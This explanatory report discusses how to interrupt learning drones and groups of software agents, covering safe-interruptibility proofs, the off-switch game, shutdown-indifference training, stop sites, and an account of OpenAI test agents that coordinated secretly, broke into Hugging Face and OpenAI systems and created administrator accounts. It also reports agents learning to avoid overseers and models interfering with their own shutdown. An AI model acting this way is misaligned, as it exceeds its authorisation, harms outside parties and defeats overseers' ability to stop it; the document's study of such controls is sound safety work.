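If units learn from experience, a conductor's interventions can change how they behave later. Suppose a search drone earns a reward for each hectare it covers. If the conductor often stops it near the ground station, where she can see it, it earns less there and may learn to stay out of her sight. Rewards can also make a unit seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose rewards are negative until it shuts down and zero afterwards. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not useful.

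Units like these use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The program learns from many attempts to estimate the total reward that each action leads to in each state, usually giving less weight to later rewards. It mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

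To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as something its surroundings do to it. Their model has three parts:

- a trigger, such as a signal from a remote control or the edge of a cliff;
- an interruption policy, meaning what the robot does while interrupted, such as halting or backing away;
- a number θ between 0 and 1, which limits how likely the robot is to respond to the trigger.

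A learning method is safely interruptible if the robot eventually chooses its own actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. More exactly, the gap in expected reward between its own policy and the best possible one must shrink to zero over time, for any trigger and any interruption policy, with some θ that rises to 1. A safely interruptible warehouse robot does not learn to avoid the person who often has to fetch it from the rain, so it keeps going out for boxes, even though it receives less reward than a robot that stays indoors.

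The model needs θ because a robot that always obeys an interruption in one place may never find out what its other actions there lead to. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − c/ln t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot could still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but slows exploration. A stop button that works only 93 per cent of the time is too unreliable for a real drone, so designers would have to do this part of the training in simulation. Alternatively, they could accept that the drone never learns the best action in places where the conductor always stops it, which matters little in an airport's approach path.

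*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out this dependence on a slow schedule and proposes a different method. During an interruption, the robot receives simulated inputs in which it is still working and earning rewards. For a drone in a swarm, the simulation would also have to include its neighbours.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

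- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If an interruption forces a poor action in s′, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so it lowers its estimate of the action that led the robot there.

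Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with an example in which γ is 0.5. A robot can stay in place A and earn 0.9 per step, or follow a route through place B and earn 1 per step. People interrupt it only in B, and it then earns nothing for that step. Without interruptions, the route through B is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in A is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the route through B is worth no more than 1.75. With Q-learning, the robot still learns a value of 2 for the route, so it keeps going to B. With Sarsa, it learns the lower value and stays in A, where nobody interrupts it.

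Sarsa needs only a small correction. When an interruption forces the robot's action, Sarsa's update target should use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs for both methods assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards and that there are a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. A crashed drone violates the last assumption because it cannot return to any other state. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of worlds, but they do not know whether every learning method can be made safe to interrupt. They also leave open how to handle stops announced in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. A robot should prepare for such a stop without trying to prevent it.

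### Two cars that learn from each other

In a group, stopping one unit also changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Each car earns rewards for getting ahead quickly and loses a little for being too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

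*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning. Adam's brake pedal meets that standard and works the whole time, but Bob's car has learned to drive in a way that makes the pedal dangerous to use. A conductor would have the same problem if her drones learned to fly so close together that halting one caused a collision.

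Giving each car a learning method that is safe on its own does not solve this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, which learns from the interruptions of Adam's. And since the best policy for one car depends on what the other has learned, "as good as the best policy" is no longer a clear standard. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions:

1. The units keep trying every action in every state, even as θ rises to 1.
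2. Given the current state, actions and estimates, the way each unit updates its estimates does not depend on θ.

Whether units meet the second condition depends on what they observe. Suppose vehicles A and B must meet in aisle 1 or 2 to hand over a load. Each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same aisle and 0 otherwise. Left alone, B chooses aisle 1 in 90 per cent of runs, but a supervisor sends it to aisle 2 in half of all runs.

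| Runs that A learns from | Average reward in aisle 1 | Average reward in aisle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Half of runs interrupted | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Half interrupted, those runs discarded | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If A is an independent learner, meaning that it records only its own actions, it comes to prefer aisle 2 and goes to the wrong aisle when the supervisor stops intervening. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a similar matching game to prove that independent learners can fail the second condition even with Q-learning.

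If A also records B's actions, it is a joint action learner. It learns that meeting in aisle 1 earns 1 and that going there alone earns 0, which is true however often the supervisor intervenes. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners are safe if they use a method such as Q-learning and explore enough. But the tables grow quickly with the number of units. With five possible actions each, ten units have nearly 10 million joint actions in every state, and 1,000 drones have about 10⁶⁹⁹.

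### Discarding interrupted experience

Independent learners can meet both conditions if they receive a signal after each step showing whether any unit was interrupted. They then discard the steps with interruptions and learn from the rest, as in the last row of the table.

In a large swarm, discarding every step in which any drone is interrupted wastes a lot of experience. If the conductor interrupts each of 1,000 drones independently in one step out of 1,000, only 37 per cent of steps are free of interruptions. If she interrupts each drone in one step out of 100, only about 4 steps in 100,000 are. A drone could instead discard only the steps in which a nearby drone is interrupted, but the proof does not cover this.

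Discarding the wrong steps can also distort what the drones learn. The proof assumes that whether someone interrupts depends on the state and the chosen actions, not on what happens next. Suppose the conductor stops a drone because it has just clipped a tree. If the log marks that step as interrupted, the drone discards the evidence that its manoeuvre was dangerous. The log should start marking with the next step.

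El Mhamdi and colleagues prove these results for units that keep tables, and they report no experiments. They warn that a neural network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into. Even with tables, interruptions make some situations more common, so they can affect which of several stable patterns the group settles into.

### Handing control back

An override can also cause trouble after training has ended. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone flying through traffic. Its sensors detected the traffic only partly, so its neural network kept a memory of earlier observations. During an override, this memory filled with the results of manoeuvres that the network had not chosen. The drone was more likely to collide after the network regained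 control.

Conrad and colleagues gave the network two extra inputs: the action it had proposed and a flag showing whether someone had replaced that action. The best of three designs using these inputs had 74 per cent fewer collisions after an override than the standard network, and flew no worse without overrides. The standard network was also trained with interruptions, so that training alone was not enough to achieve the reduction. During training, the researchers did not credit or blame the network's proposals for steps in which a supervisor had chosen the action, but they still used those steps to train its memory.

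The comparison left out runs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds afterwards, to avoid counting a supervisor's mistakes as the network's. It therefore does not measure the risk of collision just after control returns. It also tested only one learning drone, at constant speed in a flat area 20 metres square. A conductor who ends an override of forty drones returns control to forty networks at once, so she has good reason to space the drones out first.

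### The off-switch game

Even if past interruptions have not biased a machine, it may have a reason to prevent the next one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with one robot, one human and one decision. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

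Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is, but the robot does not.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Proposing is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

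Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Proposing is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. This falls to zero at e = 3/7, so if the human is wrong more than 3 times in 7, the robot does better by switching itself off.

A more confident robot may bypass the human instead. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting without asking is worth 7 and proposing is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot acts without asking if the human errs more than 2 times in 11. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a wrongly confident robot bypasses the human for the same reason. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because it would then be of little use.

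The constant e used here simplifies the paper's assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In both papers the human is the robot's only source of information about the action. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

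This result covers one machine and one human. In a swarm, every proposal also takes up the conductor's time. If each minute of waiting subtracts one point in the first example, a drone that has to wait more than six minutes scores higher by switching off than by asking, even if the conductor never makes mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents, but obtains the desired deference only in particular cases. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions, with an AI agent choosing each time whether to act or ask. There the agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

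### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. A drone trained this way would prefer covering ten hectares in a 20-minute flight to covering eight, but would have no preference between a 20-minute flight and a 30-minute one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will not sacrifice anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely. The drone would therefore have no reason to use battery power to evade an order to land.

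The training method lowers an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested it on simple agents in grid-shaped worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and two language models. In a new setting where the language models could pay to influence when they shut down, training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other. This is a large improvement, but the method is still far too unreliable to replace a working stop.

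Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this indifference sacrifices too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that prolongs the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent collects 100. An agent trained to be neutral chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares its result at each length only with the best possible result at that length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A neutral drone might also have no reason to recharge its battery, unless its designers separately programmed it to do so.

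Thorstad also questions whether agents would resist shutdown as readily as some theorems suggest. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about human preferences would have a reason to comply. The reasoning in the off-switch game is similar, and in both cases the agent has less reason to obey a conductor it considers badly informed.

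## Stopping groups of software agents

AI agents are software that can place an order or make a payment in seconds. Each consists of a model, which generates text, and an ordinary program, which acts on that text. The program sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a proposed action, such as sending an email. The program sends the email, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model to get the next step.

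Perez points out that the model's request does nothing by itself. Only the program can carry it out, because the program holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services). The conductor can therefore revoke a credential or close a connection whatever the model writes. For the same reason, however, halting the model does not stop an action that the program has already started.

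Suppose 50 agents are using a shared task list to arrange supplies for the flood rescue. Each agent claims a task, does it and marks it done. The conductor discovers that the list gives the wrong address for the warehouse and wants to stop all the agents. By then, three agents have sent requests to outside services. One has ordered 400 blankets from a supplier, one has emailed 30 volunteer drivers, and one has told a bank to make a payment at 6 p.m. The other 47 have only read documents and written drafts.

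### Seven places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. He adds a seventh, the channel through which agents communicate, because of an incident at the AI company OpenAI in July 2026. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the agents.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | New proposals for the 50 agents | Programs carry out the proposals they already have |
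| Access to tools and services | Deployer | New emails, orders or payments through the blocked tool | A program may try again or use another tool |
| The server that runs the programs | Deployer or cloud company | The programs on that server | The model stays available, and the programs can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | Answers to everyone who uses those servers | The programs, with requests already under way |
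| The processors in the model's servers | Chip maker or regulator | The model's computing on those processors | Programs on other machines |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | All machines on that supply | Programs on other machines |
| The channel between agents | Whoever runs the shared service | New messages and handovers of tasks | Each agent continues with the task it has |

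A halt at any of these sites does not cancel the three outside requests. The supplier still packs the blankets, the drivers set out for the wrong address, and the bank makes the payment at 6 p.m. The conductor can still cancel the payment, and perhaps the order, but she can only send the drivers a correction. Some actions are harder to reverse. Perez describes an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent does not bring the investments back, and buying them again may cost more.

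Stopping agents by controlling the processors they run on is mostly still a proposal. Export controls restrict who may acquire advanced processors, but they do not stop one that is already running. Perez describes designs for processors that would run on a lease from the manufacturer or a regulator. Shutting down processors would be a poor way to stop 50 agents, because the same processors may be serving thousands of other customers.

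Cutting the power is also a poor first choice because it may corrupt the logs the conductor needs to find out which three agents have sent requests and to whom.

In this example, the conductor should probably begin by blocking the agents' access to all outside tools, so that the programs keep running but cannot send anything more. Next she copies their records, then ends the programs and revokes their credentials. Perez's numbering of the sites is not a shutdown sequence. If the conductor started with the model instead, the programs could still carry out the proposals they already had, and a program that can cope with outages might switch to another company's model. If she started by shutting down the programs' server, she could lose the record of a request whose reply had not yet arrived.

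Speed is another reason to block the tools first, since the deployer controls them directly. If each of 50 agents acts every 20 seconds, the group takes 150 actions a minute. A block that takes two seconds to work lets about five more actions through. If the conductor instead has to phone the model provider and wait 20 minutes, the agents take another 3,000 actions.

### Stopping three agents out of 50

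The conductor might prefer to stop only the three agents that have contacted outside services and let the others keep drafting. But the others may then take over the stopped agents' tasks from the shared task list. Such lists often release a task when the agent working on it stops responding, so that a crashed program doesn't hold up the work. If the list releases tasks after ten minutes, another agent may claim "order blankets" and buy 400 more. Drones that take over a silent neighbour's search area create the same problem.

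So she has to put the three tasks on hold as well as stop the three agents. She also has to correct the address in the list and in the records of agents that have already read it, because the program sends each agent's record to the model at every step.

### Pausing and checkpoints

Pausing is easier for a software agent than for a drone, since a paused program uses no battery and cannot fall. A typical language model also keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's program sends it the whole record each time. The program can save that record, the task and any working files as a checkpoint, and continue from it later.

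A pause is awkward when it comes after a program has sent a request but before the reply has arrived. Suppose the first agent is paused just after it orders the blankets. Its checkpoint contains an order but no confirmation. If the agent sends the order again when it resumes, the supplier may deliver 800 blankets. If it doesn't, and the first order never arrived, the supplier will deliver none.

One solution is to give each order a unique number and save it before sending the order. The program can then repeat the order safely, provided the supplier's system ignores a second order with the same number. If it doesn't, someone has to ask the supplier whether the first order arrived. The program can also avoid most of this uncertainty by pausing only between steps, after it has received any reply it is waiting for. The wait needs a time limit, because some replies take minutes and a few never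 come.

In a group, the checkpoints must also agree on which agent holds each task. Suppose agent A hands the blanket order to agent B two seconds after noon. If the software saved A's state at noon and B's state five seconds later, both checkpoints contain the task, and both agents will order blankets when they resume. If it saved B's state at noon and A's five seconds later, neither checkpoint contains the task, and neither agent will order blankets. The orchestrator can prevent both errors by freezing all handovers, waiting for messages in transit to arrive, and then saving all 50 states.

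Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not undo its actions in the outside world. If the conductor returns the agents to a checkpoint from before the mistake, the agent that emailed the drivers will have no record of those emails. She should keep the log from after the checkpoint and add the outside actions it lists to the restored records. According to Perez, many deployed agents lack rollback (a way to undo changes) and other safeguards that would contain such failures.

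A paused agent's credentials should not stay valid overnight, because anyone who restarted the program could use them. The orchestrator can instead issue credentials that expire after ten minutes unless renewed. Ten minutes after the last renewal, no agent can log in with them, including a copy running on a server the conductor has forgotten. The 6 p.m. payment would still go ahead, because the bank already has the instruction. Before the agents resume, the conductor needs the same checks and staged restart as for the drones.

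### Controls outside the agent's reasoning

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which places stop controls outside the agent's reasoning, also recommends that they rise in steps from throttling to pausing, isolation and termination. For the 50 agents, the steps could work like this:

- Throttling reduces the group from 150 actions a minute to 15 while the conductor finds out what is wrong.
- Pausing suspends the agents and saves their checkpoints.
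- Isolation cuts the agents off from tools, networks and one another, but preserves them for investigation.
- Termination ends the programs and revokes their credentials.

The early steps are easy to reverse, so the conductor can take them on weak evidence. She should be able to skip them if an agent is already doing serious harm.

Throttling also gives people time to react. Perez reports that a monitor built by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori detected about 95 per cent of violations by agents that drifted from their task, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. At one step every 20 seconds, that is 74 seconds' warning. Software can pause an agent in that time, but a person would struggle to read the record and decide what to do. If the monitor first slows the agent to a tenth of its speed, the person has about 12 minutes.

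A model that receives an instruction to stop as text processes it as more input, and may or may not act on it. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, but the scenarios were artificial and the models often showed signs of suspecting a test. Nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. If the program ends on a signal from the operating system, stopping it does not depend on the model's response.

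Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that took orders from a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A stop control outside the model can check a digital signature, as the search drones do, and ignore the display name.

Buyers can rarely tell from public documents which of these controls an agent has. Perez cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Leon Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 deployed agents. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56 per cent. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Perez adds that most of the developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Some agents may have stop buttons that their developers haven't documented, but a conductor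 can't plan to use them.

Before she relies on a product, she needs to know whether it can stop a single agent, whether it can pause one without losing its work, and whether a stop cancels queued actions. If the product can only stop all the agents at once, stopping the one that emailed the drivers also stops 49 others, including one that may be halfway through arranging transport for a patient. That disruption gives her a reason to hesitate, and the faulty agent keeps working while she does.

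### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

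OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Two are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at the company for a total of six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Reading every message at five seconds each would take about 97 hours, so people could not have followed the conversation without software to pick out the important parts.

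In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the figures cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as part of the incident. The times of OpenAI's alerts and stops come from its own report.

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's working systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agent it was.

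Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without this knowledge because it controlled its own accounts and servers. Perez lists access to tools and services as something the deployer controls, but an outside service can also close its end of the connection. Stopping the intrusion protected only Hugging Face; OpenAI's evaluations continued, and by 19 July agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

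On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation and began stopping the evaluation's runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

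Ending the runs did not remove everything the agents had set up. At 16:48, while staff were still investigating, an agent had created a new administrator account. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Until then, anyone with the account's credentials might have been able to use it to regain access.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after each had held part of the evidence for days. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

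### Noticing, attributing and halting

Noticing, attributing and halting the incident each took a different length of time. In the table, the times for noticing and attributing run from the first access to Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About two days at most | More than eight days, through an alert about other activity |
| Attribute | Nine days, with OpenAI's help | Nine days, with Hugging Face's help |
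| Halt | On 13 July, in its own systems only | Began 5 hours 34 minutes after its alert and continued for ten days |

OpenAI's halt took so long because it needed action at most of the sites on Perez's list. By 20 July the company had stopped the evaluation, blocked anyone from restarting it, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and restricted the network. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version from the same family that staff had missed. An operator cannot stop a copy that nobody has listed, so it needs an up-to-date inventory of its agents and models as much as it needs a stop command.

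Tracing the agents to their operator took almost as long as everything before it, and a faster method would have helped both companies. If agents' requests carried a verifiable label naming their operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. But an agent using someone else's credentials may send no label or a false one, so the operator's own logs are more dependable, provided that the agents cannot alter them and that someone compares them with outside reports.

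### The warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly linked the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using a shared server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

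The company had noticed the agents and knew whose they were, so the delay in this case came from a decision. A pause might have been easier to choose than a full stop, because the evaluation could have resumed the next day if the activity had proved harmless.

OpenAI acted on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the server unavailable. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

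Closing the channel between agents had therefore worked for only about three days. OpenAI attributes this to the research model's training, which took place while the first board existed and reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. Rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI's incident response leaders had also not recognised how important the messages were, so they restarted the agents before anyone had dealt with the cause.

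### A 30-minute rule for pausing

OpenAI has since changed how it decides to pause. It is extending software that checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt all runs of a given type, with a given kind of agent or on a given task.

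The rule makes pausing the default when people are unsure. It is practical only if a pause loses little work, which is a good reason to save checkpoints often.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Allowing half an hour for the notification and another half an hour for the decision, that would have left plenty of time to pause the agents. However, the company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An early warning may also not be enough. After the alert of 27 June, the responders understood what the agents were doing and still let them continue. The new rule would have changed the outcome only if staff had treated unauthorised messages between test agents as a real alarm, even though the messages came from the company's own evaluation.

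Limiting how much text a model can generate on a task could stop some agents before any alarm goes off. A program can count the text and pause the agent at a set amount, without judging whether the agent is misbehaving. A person can then check whether the task is possible at all. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. The drawback for OpenAI is that a low limit would make the evaluation underestimate the models' abilities.

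## Who holds control when units act on their own

Interruption authority is the recognised power to order a stop, together with the rules on who has it and when. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the agents continue in June 2026, nobody doubted that the company had the right to stop them. It is often less clear who has that right when a swarm operates in a public place. Suppose a search drone is hovering above a flooded street. The conductor wants it to stay, a resident wants it to leave, the police want the airspace clear for a helicopter, and the manufacturer has just found a fault in its software.

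### Eight parties and one order of priority

Each party that may claim control of a unit has knowledge that the others lack.

| Party | What it knows best | What it should be able to order |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own safety functions | Obstacles it may hit within seconds | Swerve, slow down or halt |
| A person beside the unit | What is happening around it | Stop that unit |
| The conductor | The task and the state of the swarm | Any command within the owner's limits |
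| A second operator | One area or group of units | Any command to that group, and a stop for the rest |
| The owner | Staff, costs and permits | Limits before a mission, and withdrawal from service |
| The manufacturer or model provider | Faults common to one design | Withdrawal of a faulty version |
| Emergency services | Dangers and rescue work at the scene | Stop units or clear an area |
| The state | Risks across many fleets | Ground or restrict a type of machine |

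Ranking these parties from top to bottom would not work. A police officer should be able to clear the drones out of a helicopter's path, but she has no reason to outrank the conductor on which roof to search next. It makes more sense to rank the kinds of command, for example in this order:

1. An independent cut-off, for a unit that no longer responds properly.
2. The unit's own avoidance of an immediate collision.
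3. An order to stop or clear an area, from anyone entitled to give it.
4. Other commands from the conductor or the operator in charge of the unit.
5. The unit's own choice of how to do its task.

Many parties can restrict a unit under this order, but few can set it to work. A restriction also has to leave the unit in a safe state, so if the manufacturer withdraws a software version while drones are flying, the drones should land before they shut down.

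### When the conductor orders "hold" and the drone needs to move

Suppose the conductor has ordered all 1,000 drones to hold position, but one missed the command and is flying at 10 metres per second towards a hovering neighbour 20 metres away. They will collide in two seconds. The conductor is unlikely to notice in time, let alone respond, but the hovering drone can move 2 metres aside in under a second.

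The drone should therefore move, hold its new position and report what it did. Her order remains in force, so the drone does not go back to searching. Collision avoidance has priority only over the drone's movement, and only until the danger has passed.

Aviation adopted a similar rule after a disaster. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing courses over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinated by radio, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

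The onboard systems had warned one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crews did not both follow the warnings, and the controller did not know about them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, later stated explicitly that pilots must follow such a warning even when it contradicts the controller.

The same danger arises in a swarm if some drones give priority to the conductor and others to collision avoidance. A software update that changes this priority should therefore reach every drone before any takes off.

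Onboard avoidance can also be wrong. A drone with a dirty camera might detect an obstacle that isn't there and keep retreating from it. Designers can limit how far a drone may move from its hold position, perhaps to 10 metres, and make it land if it reaches that limit. An independent cut-off has to rank above collision avoidance because the avoidance software may have failed.

If the conductor orders a warehouse robot to move while its proximity sensor has paused it, the robot should stay paused, because the obstacle may be a person she cannot see. If she suspects the sensor is faulty, she should send someone to check.

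### Two operators and one swarm

A second operator can share the work but may also contradict the first. In *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms*, Miyauchi (2024) avoids most conflicts by letting each robot follow at most one operator at a time. An operator who needs more robots sends a request, and the other operator decides whether to send any. Any robots sent travel along a chain of other robots that links the two teams and relays the operators' messages.

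In simulations with 30 robots, Miyauchi compared this exchange with moving the entire team to the operator who asked for help. Each method ran 50 times, with software simulating the operators.

| Average | Exchanging robots | Moving the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish all tasks | 462 seconds | 482 seconds |
| Wait for help | 87 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Distance travelled after a request | 21 metres | 100 metres |

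The exchange saved only about 4 per cent of the total time but nearly halved the wait, because an operator could send some robots while the others finished their task.

In a further study, 52 people worked in pairs, each pair sharing 20 simulated robots. Each participant drove a lead robot and saw only its camera view, without a map. Each task required 1 to 12 robots, so partners sometimes had to combine their teams. Every pair worked under two conditions, one in which they could exchange robots and one in which they couldn't. Partners in some pairs could talk to each other, while those in other pairs could only send messages through the swarm.

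Miyauchi reports that exchanging robots encouraged operators to switch between working separately and together. It also reduced the robots' energy use but slightly increased the operators' workload. Later simulations extended the method to six operators and 144 robots.

Participants could request and send robots, but their screen had no command to stop the whole swarm, so the experiments don't show what should happen when two operators disagree about a stop. Robots in the linking chain, or moving from one team to the other, follow neither operator, but a stop from either should work on them too.

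Suppose one operator sees a helicopter and orders a group of drones to hold. A second later, another operator, who has not seen it, orders the same drones to continue. If they obey the latest command, they fly towards the helicopter. It is safer for an order to stop or pause to override an order to move, whichever came last. The drones then resume only when every operator who halted them has agreed, much as a locked-out machine stays off until every worker has removed their padlock.

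One forgotten hold could keep the swarm grounded, so each hold should carry a name and a reason, and pass to the next operator when a shift ends.

A handover also needs a precise moment when command passes. The outgoing operator offers control, and the incoming one checks the current holds, overrides and silent units before accepting. The orchestrator then records the change and gives it a number, as it does for a restart, so that drones ignore older ordinary commands. If the connection fails before the orchestrator records the change, the outgoing operator stays in charge. Either operator should be able to stop the drones at any point during the handover.

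### Should anyone be able to press stop?

A stop control that anyone can use will sometimes be used without good reason, but restricting access may mean the stop comes too late. Perez gives examples of both problems from public transport. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing.

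After the fatal accident in Somerville, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about its escalator stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign was the reason, but publicity is a cheap way to make an existing button more useful.

Giving only experts the power to stop a swarm does not guarantee they will use it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches.

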